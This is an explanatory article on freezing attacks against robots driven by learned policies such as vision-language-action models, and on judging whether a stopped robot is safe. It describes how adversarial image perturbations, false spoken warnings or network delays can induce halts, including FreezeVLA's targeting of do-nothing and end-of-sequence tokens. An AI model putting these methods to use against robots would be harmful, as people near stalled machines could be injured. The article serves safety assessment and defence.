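# Freezing attacks on robots, and why a stopped robot can still be unsafe

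## How a robot policy acts, and the ways it can stop

A freezing attack aims to make a robot stop acting, or keep acting without making progress. The attacker doesn't need to touch the motors. An altered camera image, a spoken sentence or a slowed network link can be enough if the robot's control software responds by stopping the robot.

Safety engineers usually treat a stop as the right response to trouble, so a halt that an attacker causes (an induced halt) can pass for one with a legitimate reason, such as an obstacle, a fault or a finished task (a genuine halt). How much an induced halt matters depends on what the robot was doing. It harms nobody if an arm is above an empty table, but it might if the arm is holding up a patient.

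Much of the recent research concerns robots that run on a learned policy, a program that turns observations and instructions into actions. Engineers train the policy on data instead of writing it rule by rule. A simple task shows where such a robot can stop. A table-mounted arm with a camera and a gripper is told to pick up a cup.

### From the camera to the motors

Each pass through the control loop begins with an observation: one or more camera images, usually together with the arm's joint angles and gripper opening. The policy combines the observation with the instruction and returns a movement. In many current systems the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Designers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, and training it further to produce robot actions. Older robots divided this work among separate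 modules for perception, planning and control. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that a VLA compresses these modules into one model. The robot may then move without first producing a written plan that a supervisor could check, such as "the cup is behind the plate, go around it".

A language model emits tokens, discrete symbols from a fixed vocabulary, but a robot arm needs distances and angles. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, therefore uses action tokens, which stand for movements. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), for each dimension of movement, the designers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. They then replaced the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with tokens for these bins. *SCALE* (2026), a paper on uncertainty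 in VLAs, explains that the model emits seven action tokens at each control step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. If the forward and backward movements in the training data ranged from 2 cm back to 2 cm ahead, each bin would cover about 0.16 mm. One of the 256 tokens would stand for moving 1 cm towards the cup, and another for staying still.

Other models compress several control steps at once. π0-FAST, which *SCALE* also describes, encodes a stretch of movement as a token sequence of varying length, so it needs an end marker. The attack in *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) targets OpenVLA's token for doing nothing. In SpatialVLA and π0, it targets the end-of-sequence token, so that the output ends before it contains a movement.

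Many newer policies don't output action tokens. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, starts from random numbers and refines them into continuous values in a few steps, a method called flow matching. The output always has the same number of actions, so an attacker has no end marker to trigger. To freeze such a policy, the attacker would have to make it output actions that keep the robot still.

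Whatever form the output takes, one call to the model usually yields several actions, called an action chunk, which the robot executes in order. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) ran π0.5 with chunks of 50 actions at 50 actions a second. In their baseline, the arm executed the first 25 actions, which took half a second, and then paused while the policy computed a new chunk. If someone nudges the cup during that half second, the gripper still heads for where the cup stood in the last image, and the arm does not react until the next chunk. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes the chunk as a queue of low-level commands. The model that fills the queue can run on a remote server, in which case the network connection can also fail.

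The queue feeds a low-level controller, which converts a target position for the gripper into joint angles and drives the motors towards them. *Polybot* (2023) describes two versions of this controller for each robot. The blocking version completes one movement before it starts the next, while the nonblocking version switches to a new target at fixed intervals, even if the current movement is unfinished. If commands stop arriving, a blocking controller still completes the movement it has begun.

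The safety controller is separate hardware or firmware that runs alongside this chain and can stop the arm whatever the policy outputs. It typically takes a few simple inputs, such as an emergency-stop button, perhaps a guard door or a scanner, and joint positions, speeds and forces, which it compares with fixed limits. It usually receives neither the instruction nor the policy's output. When Black and colleagues added 100 to 200 ms of delay to their policy, two of the execution methods they compared made the arm oscillate so strongly that it exceeded a limit and triggered the robot's protective stop. An arm that stands still when it should be lifting a cup exceeds no limit, so a safety controller of this kind does not react.

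### Four ways to miss the cup

If the reach stalls with the gripper 10 cm from the cup, the cause could be the policy's output, its timing, or movement that brings the gripper no closer to the cup. The state of the motors depends on the cause.

The policy may output no action. A do-nothing token is still a command, and an arm under position control, which steers towards a target position, holds its pose with the motors powered. An empty answer is less predictable, because the result depends on the software around the policy:

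- The arm may hold its last target.
- It may run through the rest of the old chunk. With 25 of 50 actions left, that means another half second of movement.
- A watchdog, a timer that triggers a set response when expected commands do not arrive, may cut the power. On many arms brakes then lock the joints. An arm without brakes sags.

Machine-safety standards sort stops into categories partly by whether the motors keep their power. A robot under force control needs a stream of commands even to hold still. Black and colleagues note that there is no concept of "holding position" in their simulated tasks, which use force control.

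The policy may instead output a stop. The robot in *Q-Transformer* (2023) had eight action dimensions, one of which encoded whether to end the episode, and the policy earned its reward only if it triggered that output after completing the task. An input that makes the task look complete can therefore trigger a stop. Similarly, a robot directed by a language model may rightly stop when a person's hand is next to the cup, but a false spoken warning about a hand can have the same effect. In either case, the arm slows down and holds its pose, or retracts to a rest position if someone has programmed one.

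A third possibility is that the policy's actions arrive too late. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines the inference delay as the time between an observation and the moment its actions become available, including network time. Black and colleagues count the delay in control steps. If the policy needs δ milliseconds and the controller takes a step every Δt milliseconds, the delay is δ/Δt rounded down, or d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋. They cite a version of OpenVLA that other researchers had tuned for speed, which still needed 321 ms. At 50 steps a second, Δt is 20 ms, so d = 16 and the robot goes sixteen steps without a fresh action.

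Designers choose what the arm does while the model computes the next chunk of actions. Under synchronous execution, as *FASTER* (2026) describes it, the controller pauses until new actions arrive. Under asynchronous execution, the arm continues with the old chunk. *VLASH* (2025) points out that the robot then applies an old plan to a scene that has since changed. For example, the gripper may close where the cup used to be. Asynchronous execution also hides the delay only until the old chunk runs out.

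Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Switch*, measured the pauses that remain under asynchronous execution on a real arm doing a pick-and-place task. When the arm executed 5 actions per call, it spent 2.11 seconds of an average 12.6-second task without a new command. With 20 actions per call, the idle time fell to 0.40 seconds. These averages cover only successful trials of one task. Still, in the first setting, a robot that was not under attack went without new commands for about a sixth of its working time, so pauses alone would not be enough to identify an attack. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that longer chunks make the robot react less often to new observations.

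In the remaining case, the robot's policy keeps running but makes no progress on the task. In *Learning Visual Tracking and Reaching with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an experiment with a UR10e industrial arm, the software blocked any action that would have tripped the protective stop. It left the arm in place and sent the policy another observation from the same position. If the policy outputs the same forbidden move for the same image, this can repeat until the episode ends. In other cases, the arm moves back and forth beside the cup with its motors powered and every joint within its limits, or a language model responds to each request with an alert or an instruction to wait, and the arm holds its pose.

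Ordinary failures can look much like the effects of an attack, so repeated attempts at a step are not evidence of an attacker. Black and colleagues report that π0.5 generally retries failed steps until time runs out, and that it had particular trouble with pillows when making a bed.

### What an attacker damages, and what access it takes

Security researchers classify attacks by the property they damage. An integrity attack makes the robot take a wrong action, such as knocking over the cup or picking up the knife next to it. An availability attack, such as a freezing attack, keeps the robot from doing anything useful for the user.

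The boundary between integrity and availability is less clear than their definitions suggest. Wang and colleagues breach integrity by corrupting the camera image, and the arm loses availability as a result. The reverse can also happen. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, cite older work on networked control to note that delays can destabilise a system even when every sensor value is correct. The oscillating arm in Black and colleagues' tests shows how that might look on a robot, though no attacker was involved.

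Five of the 58 attack records collected up to August 2026 by Liu and colleagues concern direct interference with execution or availability, while 29 involve cameras and other sensors. Liu and colleagues caution that these counts measure research attention and are weak evidence of how likely an attack is in deployment.

Attackers also differ in what they can access. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters and can use them to calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only supply inputs and observe the outputs. Liu and colleagues add an intermediate grey-box attacker, who knows the architecture or some of the interfaces, and a system-level attacker, who can access network links, credentials or messages between the robot's programs. A system-level attacker could delay the model's outputs without knowing anything about the model.

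Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access to the model but no access to the user's instruction. White-box access to OpenVLA is easy to get, since anyone can download the parameters. A company that has trained the model further on private data runs a somewhat different one, and an attack on the public version would need to be tested on it to see how well it carries over. The attacker also needs a way to get the altered image into the robot's input, which takes no effort in simulation, where Wang and colleagues worked.

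For attacks on images, researchers also fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any colour value. Wang and colleagues set ε = 4/255 in their main experiments. Digital images store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 could become anything from 116 to 124. A viewer would probably not notice such changes, but the attacker can change every value at once, and the input image in *Q-Transformer*, at 320 by 256 pixels, has about 246,000 of them. Wang and colleagues also varied the budget from 1/255 to 16/255. The attack almost never worked at 1/255, but its success rose steeply as the budget increased. An attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials that end in the outcome the researchers count as success, therefore means little without the budget.

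The budget ε applies only to small edits to pixels, not to a spoken sentence or a delayed network packet. Even for images, Liu and colleagues consider the size of the perturbation a poor proxy for physical risk, because one altered image changes the robot's movement, which changes the next image, and errors can grow from there.

### Why stopping counts as the safe default

The safety controller beside the cup-lifting arm is based on the assumption that stopping is the safe default, and there are good reasons for it. A stationary arm cannot hit anyone by its own motion. Stopping requires no understanding of the task, so engineers can keep the mechanism simple and test it thoroughly. It also works whatever failed earlier in the system. Liu and colleagues argue that a runtime monitor, as a last check, can still block an action that violates a safety rule after the defences around prompts, perception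 and planning have all failed. Much defence research addresses this last stage. Of the 61 defence records in the survey, 46 cover the interface where model output becomes action, and 18 cover execution and availability. A halt also gives people time to look. Ma and colleagues criticise robots for moving aggressively under high uncertainty when they should slow down and observe again.

Liu and colleagues warn that overly conservative monitors can cause frequent false stops. These are mostly a nuisance in ordinary operation, but an attacker can try to cause them deliberately by faking any condition that halts the robot. A more cautious monitor has more such conditions to fake.

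The case for stopping also rests on the assumption that the arm's own movement is the main danger and that nothing else needs immediate action. That is true when a cup is standing on a table, but much less certain when the gripper is holding a cup of hot coffee half tilted over somebody's lap.

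## How to decide whether a stop is safe

If a robot arm stops with a half-tilted cup of hot coffee over somebody's lap, nobody gets hurt as long as someone takes the cup before it spills. The same comparison works for other robots, and an assessor can make it in three steps:

1. List everything that keeps moving or changing after the robot stops.
2. Estimate the time to harm, which is the time between the robot stopping and the first injury or damage if nobody intervenes.
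3. Estimate how long people or backup equipment need to notice the stop, decide what to do and restore control.

The stop is safe only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to restore control < time to harm.

### What keeps moving

A stationary robot can still store energy. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety agency's technical manual, lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders among the places where hazardous energy can remain. If a hydraulic line ruptures, the arm can lose pressure and fall on a worker. If the arm has trapped someone's hand, the motors holding the arm in position may keep it pressed against the hand.

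Gravity matters if the robot is carrying something or has joints that move up and down. According to Schneider Electric, which makes motor drives, a motor that loses power coasts to a standstill while inertia and gravity act on the load. The company tells designers to fit a suitable external brake where safety depends on holding up a hanging load. Brakes can also fail. *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), covers automatic brake tests for existing machines.

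The robot may also have been controlling a process that continues without it. For example, a tank keeps filling if a robot arm stops before closing the valve. Nearby people and vehicles also keep moving, and people may not realise that the robot can no longer get out of their way.

### Estimating the two times

Suppose the tank has room for 100 more litres and water flows in at 2 litres a second, so it overflows after 50 seconds. Suppose also that an operator needs 20 seconds to notice the alarm, 10 seconds to work out what is wrong and 40 seconds to reach the valve and close it. The stop is unsafe because this takes 70 seconds in total, and the tank overflows 20 seconds before the valve is closed.

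Both estimates should be pessimistic, because an average response time is little use if the operator is in another room when the robot stops. A random fault could stop the arm at any point in its work, and the valve may be closed for most of that time, but an attacker who can watch the robot can wait until the valve is open. The assessor should therefore start from the worst moment in the task.

An induced halt may not set off an alarm, so people can take longer to notice it than an ordinary fault. A fallback controller, a simpler one that takes over when the policy stops, could respond much faster than a person if the attack does not affect it too.

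Control counts as restored only when the danger has passed. For example, if a robot freezes when it should be closing a valve, control is not restored until the valve is closed, even if an operator has already opened a video link to the robot.

### The safe set and inevitable collisions

The test has a formal version. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings together, including the water level and the positions of people nearby. Let S be the set of states in which nobody has come to harm and nothing is damaged, and let W be the set of things the surroundings may plausibly do. If the robot stops in state x₀ and stays stopped, the surroundings' behaviour w determines the state t seconds later, x(t; x₀, w). The stopped state is safe without any intervention if

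x(t; x₀, w) ∈ S for every w in W and every t ≥ 0.

Otherwise, the time to harm is the earliest time at which some w in W takes the system out of S. For the tank, that is 50 seconds.

A robot's safety can rarely be guaranteed without a time limit. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* approximates a related set, the viability kernel, which contains the states from which a robot has at least one way to stay safe indefinitely. The paper notes that nobody can guarantee indefinite safety in general, though it does so in two special cases. Some motion planners instead guarantee τ-safety, which means that no collision will happen within the next τ seconds. The time-to-harm test makes a similar compromise, with the response time as τ.

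Sometimes a robot can no longer avoid harm, whatever it does. In *Inevitable Collision States*, Fraichard and Asama define an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. A textbook section, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. At that speed, the vehicle will hit the wall in about 0.07 seconds. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs v²/2a = 27.8²/16 ≈ 48 metres to stop, so a stop command only softens the impact. At 10 km/h, the same brakes need about half a metre. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a fast robot has to start braking much earlier.

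A stationary robot can also be in an inevitable collision state, since the definition covers moving obstacles. Suppose a delivery robot is standing in a road and a van 30 metres away is approaching at 50 km/h. If the van does not brake, it arrives in 2.2 seconds. If the robot can roll clear in 1.5 seconds, it is not yet in an inevitable collision state. A freezing attack prevents the robot from moving, which makes the collision unavoidable unless the driver reacts.

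Some collision-avoidance methods guarantee only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens, which roboticists call passive motion safety. This suits a slow robot among pedestrians who can walk around it, but it gives little protection to the delivery robot or to anyone in the van.

The result depends heavily on what the assessor includes in W. If W includes every movement a person could physically make, hardly any state in a crowd will pass. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff et al.) points out that a robot which avoids every possible inevitable collision state in a crowd has to stop and wait too often. The paper instead estimates the probability of a collision, so that the robot can keep moving when the risk is acceptably low. For a robot in a road, W should probably include a driver who is looking at a phone, but it need not include one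 who steers at the robot on purpose.

### What the standards mean by a stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains for a robot arm:

- **Category 0:** the robot loses power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path.
- **Category 1:** the arm stops under control, along its programmed path, and loses power once it stands still.
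- **Category 2:** the arm stops under control and keeps its power.

Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches these categories to three safety functions in motor drives: safe torque off (STO), safe stop 1 (SS1) and safe stop 2 (SS2). *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2* explains that the drive actively holds its position after an SS2. A policy that outputs zero velocity can leave the arm in a similar state, but no safety function has initiated the stop or is checking that the arm stays still.

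Standards also separate stops by purpose. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button, while a protective stop comes from a device such as a scanner that detects someone approaching. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot applications, requires an emergency stop to end all hazardous machine functions and a protective stop to end those that the protective device is there to control. It also sets a higher default reliability requirement for the protective stop, at performance level d compared with c for the emergency stop, on a scale from a to e.

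Manufacturers implement emergency and protective stops differently. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes an arm whose emergency stop uses STO or SS1, both of which end with the power off, and whose protective stop can also use SS2. *Robot stopping functions*, from an ABB manual, describes stop inputs that offer only categories 0 and 1 for either purpose. Someone who finds a frozen arm holding a heavy load should know which kind of stop the red button triggers before pressing it, because without motor power the brakes have to hold the arm up.

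The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also requires a normal stop, used for example at the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, the robot should make this stop safely, without unintentionally releasing its load. The emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015), exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

As of October 2026, the current edition of IEC 60204-1 is 6.1, which combines the 2016 text with an amendment (IEC, 2021). A seventh edition is in development, according to BSI's *BS EN IEC 60204-1 ED7*. Both parts of ISO 10218 date from February 2025. The EU listed them as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that applies them can presume that its robot meets the Machinery Directive's requirements on the points they cover. ISO 13850 (ISO's *Safety of machinery*, 2015) remains in force but has been under periodic review since October 2025.

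An assessor should check the scope of these documents as well as their dates. ISO (2025) limits the ISO 10218 series to industrial workplaces where the public is excluded and the operators are working adults, so the series does not cover a robot that lifts patients.

All three stop categories bring the machine to rest, but some machines need to keep working for a while after something goes wrong. A fail-safe system enters a state in which it does no harm after a fault, often by switching off. A fail-operational system keeps working despite the fault. Schorn (2021) explains that after a single failure, some automated vehicle systems must stay operational long enough to hand control to a human driver or manoeuvre the vehicle into a safe state. Texas Instruments (2020), in a paper on the car safety standard ISO 26262, allows for a safe state in which the system keeps working with reduced functionality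 for a defined time. Designers then have to analyse how long people are exposed to risk.

The time-to-harm test helps engineers choose between the two designs. If someone can respond before harm occurs, a fail-safe stop may be enough. If nobody can, the robot has to keep enough function to remove the danger itself. Engineers often duplicate hardware to preserve that function. This protects against a broken computer but may not protect against a freezing attack, because two computers that run the same policy on the same altered image will probably both freeze.

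### The same command in three settings

In each of the following cases the policy outputs zero velocity and the motors keep their power. The figures are illustrative.

If a robot arm stops over an empty table, with nothing in its gripper, nobody within reach and no process depending on it, the stop is safe. A technician might take ten minutes to arrive, but the only loss would be working time.

This result holds only if the arm stays stopped. If an altered camera image caused the halt, the arm could start moving again when the image returns to normal, perhaps while the technician is leaning over the table. The technician should remove the power or otherwise block a restart before reaching in.

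In another workshop, an arm is holding a 15 kg part 1.2 metres above a colleague who is lying under a machine. The policy would normally have put the part down by now. The part is slipping through the gripper at 1 mm a second, and 40 mm of grip remains, so it will fall after 40 seconds and reach the colleague √(2 × 1.2/9.81) ≈ 0.5 seconds later. A supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice, 15 to decide and 60 to take manual control and move the part away, which is 90 seconds in total. The supervisor would be about 50 seconds too late, so the stop is unsafe even though every joint of the arm is still. An emergency stop would not help, because the part would keep slipping. If the colleague were standing and could step aside within 5 seconds of an alarm, nobody would get hurt.

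The third robot is a vehicle that has stopped in a live traffic lane. Another car is 100 metres behind it, travelling at 100 km/h. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs about 97 metres and just stops in time. With a reaction time of 2 seconds, it hits the stationary vehicle at about 44 km/h, about 4 seconds after it was 100 metres away. A remote operator who needs 45 seconds to notice, decide and drive the vehicle out of the lane cannot prevent that collision. An automated vehicle that cannot finish its trip should reach a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss, so stopping alone does not meet the definition.

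| Where the robot stops | What keeps moving | Time to harm | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over an empty table | Nothing hazardous | No limit | 10 minutes | Passes |
| Holding a part above a person | The slipping part | 40.5 seconds | 90 seconds | Fails |
| In a live traffic lane | The car behind | About 4 seconds | 45 seconds | Fails |

A monitor that checks only the robot's speed cannot distinguish these cases. It would also need data on the grip on the part, the person below and the traffic.

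### Harm from the machine and harm from unfinished work

The falling part and the overflowing tank both result from a halt, but they need different remedies. The part injures someone because the robot was holding it, while the tank overflows because nobody closed the valve. The tank would overflow even if the arm had no power and stood behind a fence.

Stop functions mainly address harm done by the machine. Brakes can keep the arm from falling, and a power cut can prevent an unexpected restart, but neither stops the water flowing into the tank. Cutting the power may make an overflow more likely, because someone has to restart the arm before it can finish the job. The tank needs another way to shut off the flow, such as a float valve that closes by itself or an operator who can get there in time.

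Harm from unfinished work is easy to miss in a risk assessment. OSHA groups the hazards of industrial robots into eight types, from collisions and crushing to electrical faults and trips, but none specifically covers the consequences of leaving a task undone. An assessor can fill that gap by asking, for each step of the task, what happens if the robot never completes it. For the arm at the tank, the assessor would quickly see that closing the valve is dangerous to leave unfinished, while wiping it afterwards is not.

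## What a stop does in factories, warehouses and operating rooms

If a robot arm has pinned someone's hand against a workbench, it must let go, because stopping would keep the hand trapped. When industrial robots stop, they can also cause harm by sagging, dropping a load, blocking a route or falling over. A surgical robot can stop with its instruments inside a patient.

The evidence is much better for surgery than for factories and warehouses. Hospitals and manufacturers have reported thousands of faults in surgical robots to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including many that interrupted an operation. The factory and warehouse examples below rest on basic mechanics and illustrative figures, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

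### When a stopped arm keeps hold of someone

According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025 distinguishes two kinds of contact between a robot and a person. In transient contact, the arm pushes a body part that can move away, while in quasi-static contact, it clamps the body part in place. Stopping the arm usually ends the danger of a push, but it can keep a clamped body part trapped.

An arm under position control behaves roughly like a spring stretched between the gripper and its target. Suppose its stiffness is 5 newtons per millimetre, and a person's hand blocks the gripper 20 mm short of the target. The arm then presses on the hand with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg object. If the policy freezes and the controller keeps the last target, the arm keeps pressing just as hard.

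Cutting the power may not free a trapped hand, because the brakes then lock the joints in place. Someone has to drive the arm back from its control panel, or release the brakes and push it away. Releasing the brake on a joint that carries weight can let the arm drop onto the hand, so a second person may have to support the arm. An assessor should time this procedure with the usual shift workers, including the time they need to find the brake release.

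If the policy normally backs the arm away after touching someone, a freezing attack removes that protection. A separate force limit may still stop the arm from pressing harder.

The current ISO 10218-1 covers monitored standstill, a safety function that checks whether a powered robot stays still, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*. This function addresses an unexpected restart, but it would not help the person with the trapped hand, because an arm can stay still while clamping someone.

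iTeh Standards also notes that part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine and leaves the hazards of particular applications to part 2. The gripper, the workbench and the space around them largely determine whether a person can get free. An assessor therefore has to check the finished installation and cannot rely on the arm's conformity to part 1.

### Sagging joints and dropped loads

If the motor of a joint that carries weight loses power before the brake grips, the joint can fall freely for a moment. The distance is

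d = ½gt²,

where g is 9.81 m/s² and t is the delay. A brake that needs 0.1 seconds to grip lets the arm drop about 5 cm, and one that needs 0.2 seconds lets it drop about 20 cm. If the arm was already moving down at 0.5 m/s, the drop in the first 0.1 seconds doubles to about 10 cm. The arm then travels a little further while the brake slows it. Gear friction and counterweights usually make the real drop smaller, but 5 cm is enough to crush a finger between the gripper and a table.

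The arm sags when a watchdog, or a colleague trying to help, responds to a freezing attack by cutting power to the motors. The attack alone doesn't cause this drop if it leaves the motors powered. A category 1 stop reduces the risk if the brake engages before the power goes off.

Grippers differ in what happens to the load. One that a spring holds closed keeps its grip without power, while an ordinary electromagnet lets go at once. A vacuum gripper falls somewhere in between. For example, a suction cup 50 mm across, with the pressure inside 60 kilopascals below that of the surrounding air, can hold

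60,000 × π × 0.025² ≈ 118 newtons.

A 5 kg part weighs about 49 newtons, which the suction cup holds easily. If the pump loses power and a valve traps the vacuum, air still leaks in slowly. If the pressure difference halves every 20 seconds, the part falls after about 25 seconds. Without the valve, it might fall almost immediately.

In this example, people have 25 seconds to clear the area or support the part. The assessor should find out whether the emergency stop also cuts the gripper's supply. If it does, the 25 seconds start when someone presses the button. Otherwise, a frozen arm can hold the part for as long as the pump runs.

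### Blocked aisles and exits

A wheeled robot can usually stop without falling or dropping anything, so stopping is a sensible default in a wide aisle. In a narrow aisle, a stopped robot becomes an obstacle. A robot 0.8 metres wide that stops in the middle of a 2-metre aisle leaves 0.6 metres on each side, which is enough for most people to get past but not for a pallet truck.

A robot that stops in front of an emergency exit may harm nobody for months, but if a fire breaks out, people can come to harm within minutes or sooner. A robot stopped in a fire doorway could also keep the door from closing and let smoke through. An assessor should therefore include fire among the plausible events in the robot's surroundings, even if the robot would not cause it.

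Staff may not be able to push a stopped robot aside, because many mobile robots have brakes that lock the wheels when the power goes off. With locked wheels and a friction coefficient of 0.6, a 300 kg robot takes almost 1,800 newtons to slide, more than one person can normally manage. A manual brake release solves this only if people nearby know where it is and can reach it.

An attack or fault that affects a shared policy, server or network can halt many robots at once, and so could a false warning over a warehouse loudspeaker. If 200 robots stopped and each needed two minutes of attention, four technicians would take 100 minutes to restart them. Even a single robot stopped at a crossing can cause a queue. If another robot arrives every six seconds, ten will be waiting after a minute.

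If an attacker stopped the robots, most warehouses would probably lose mainly working time. Injuries are conjecture, but whether stopped robots could block an exit is worth checking, because people may not notice until they need to get out.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

A legged robot has to keep making small corrections to stay upright. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* contrasts these robots with industrial robots fixed in place. Novanta, a company in the ISO working group on the subject, describes loss of stability as the central design problem.

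The time available is short. As a simplification, treat the robot as a weight on top of a rigid pole of height h. If the controller stops correcting the balance, an initial lean θ₀ grows approximately as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(h/g).

For a weight 0.9 metres above the ground, τ is about 0.3 seconds. A lean of 1° grows to 20° in about 1.1 seconds, and by then the robot will probably fall. If the power goes off and the knees fold, the weight can drop 0.8 metres in about 0.4 seconds. Either way, a person standing next to the robot has little time to step away.

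The effect of a freezing attack depends on which part of the software freezes. Many designs separate the policy that chooses the next task from the controller that keeps the robot balanced. If only the policy freezes, the robot may remain standing. If the balance controller also stops, or an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot falls. Having the robot sit or kneel before cutting the power is safer, but this requires a working balance controller and some free floor space.

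Existing industrial standards leave a gap for robots that balance actively. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and that ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, excludes these robots. ISO 13482, on service robots, does not address industrial settings. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers actively balancing industrial robots on legs, wheels or other supports. It was a committee draft under review in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Until then, conformity to ISO 10218 alone does not show that a humanoid robot can stop safely.

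### What a halt means during an operation

ISO excludes medical uses from ISO 10218-2, so an assessor of a surgical robot has to rely on medical procedures and incident reports.

Most of the published data concern the da Vinci, a surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon controls the instruments by hand from a console a short distance from the patient. Robot arms on a cart hold the instruments, which enter the body through narrow tubes called cannulas. The incisions are too small for anyone at the bedside to reach in and take over.

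When a surgical robot stops, an instrument may be touching nothing, gripping tissue or pressing on a bleeding vessel. In the last case, keeping the instrument still helps the patient, and pulling it out could be fatal. The patient's condition can also worsen while the team looks for the fault.

Some faults need only a restart. On the da Vinci, a yellow light on the cart indicates a problem the team can handle with the power on, while a red light means the system must shut down, as Ogihara, Omata and colleagues (2024) explain in *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery*. If the robot cannot continue, the team has to convert to conventional keyhole surgery (laparoscopy in the abdomen) or open surgery.

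Sometimes the team has to get the robot away from the patient quickly, which surgeons call emergency undocking. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked a panel of 52 people with experience of robotic operations what the staff should do. The panel reached at least 80% agreement on 37 statements. If there is time to work in sequence, the procedure is roughly as follows:

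1. The surgeon announces the undocking and says whether all arms should come out or only named ones. The team confirms this and repeats which arm must stay.
2. The surgeon stops operating. Bedside staff straighten the instruments, release them from tissue and take them out before detaching the arms.
3. An arm that is controlling bleeding stays in place until someone has taken over with a hand-held instrument or through an open incision.
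4. Staff detach the arms and move the cart away, but only after the arm controlling the bleeding has come out.
5. The surgeon scrubs and joins the team at the bedside. Other staff prepare the instruments for conversion while the undocking is under way.

If the team can't control the bleeding, or the patient's heart or breathing is failing, the staff remove the instruments immediately on the surgeon's instruction. The anaesthetist leads the resuscitation. A suitably trained assistant may open the abdomen and pack the wound before the surgeon has scrubbed.

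The panel voted on individual statements, and Ryan and colleagues put them in order themselves. They also found that 12 of the 37 statements depend on the robot's design, so a hospital has to check those 12 against the manufacturer's instructions.

A frozen robot makes the second step harder, because the surgeon may be unable to open an instrument's jaws from the console. *Standardising robotic system setup*, an expert consensus, describes two manual aids, a hexagonal key that opens the instrument tip and a lever for moving the cart during a power failure. It also warns that staff cannot drive the cart away while any arm is attached to a cannula. One hospital's protocol, in *Development of a platform-specific objective assessment tool*, recommends controlling bleeding with an arm at the side so the surgical team has room to work.

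In the simulations in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, undocking took an average of 20.8 seconds with a da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with another system. Over three rounds of training, the average time before the team started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) fell from 58.2 to 31.8 seconds. A review, *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, describes another programme in which 20 simulations reduced the time to convert to open surgery by 55.2% and most of the errors involved the order of tasks.

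These teams were taking part in an exercise, so a team facing an unexplained freeze may need longer. The undocking times also leave out the time needed to notice the problem and rule out a restart. Only 28 of the 52 panel members in Ryan and colleagues' survey worked in units with a formal undocking protocol, although 35 had experienced at least one emergency undocking.

### What the incident reports contain

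*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots in an FDA database from 2000 to 2013. Of these, 8,061 were classed as malfunctions, 1,391 as injuries and 144 as deaths. Surgical teams restarted the robot in 334 cases, converted to non-robotic surgery in 780 and rescheduled the operation in 270. Some reports involved more than one of these actions. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations during the same period.

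The faults differed greatly in how often they interrupted surgery. The categories below can also overlap.

| Fault | Reports | Restarts | Conversions | Rescheduled | Reports classed as injuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| System errors | 536 | 231 | 330 | 133 | 23 |
| Loss of video or poor image | 275 | 53 | 145 | 94 | 18 |
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 3 | 38 | 5 | 119 |
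| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 193 |
| Unintended instrument operation | 1,078 | 31 | 93 | 21 | 52 |

System errors are the most similar to an induced halt, because the robot has detected a fault that requires the team to restart it or stop using it. About 62% of them led to conversion. About 4% were classed as injuries, compared with 17% of the reports about arcing or damaged tip covers. This supports stopping as a reasonable default when a surgeon and a full team are present. But the injury count may be incomplete, because 468 of the 536 system errors had "other" or no event type in the database.

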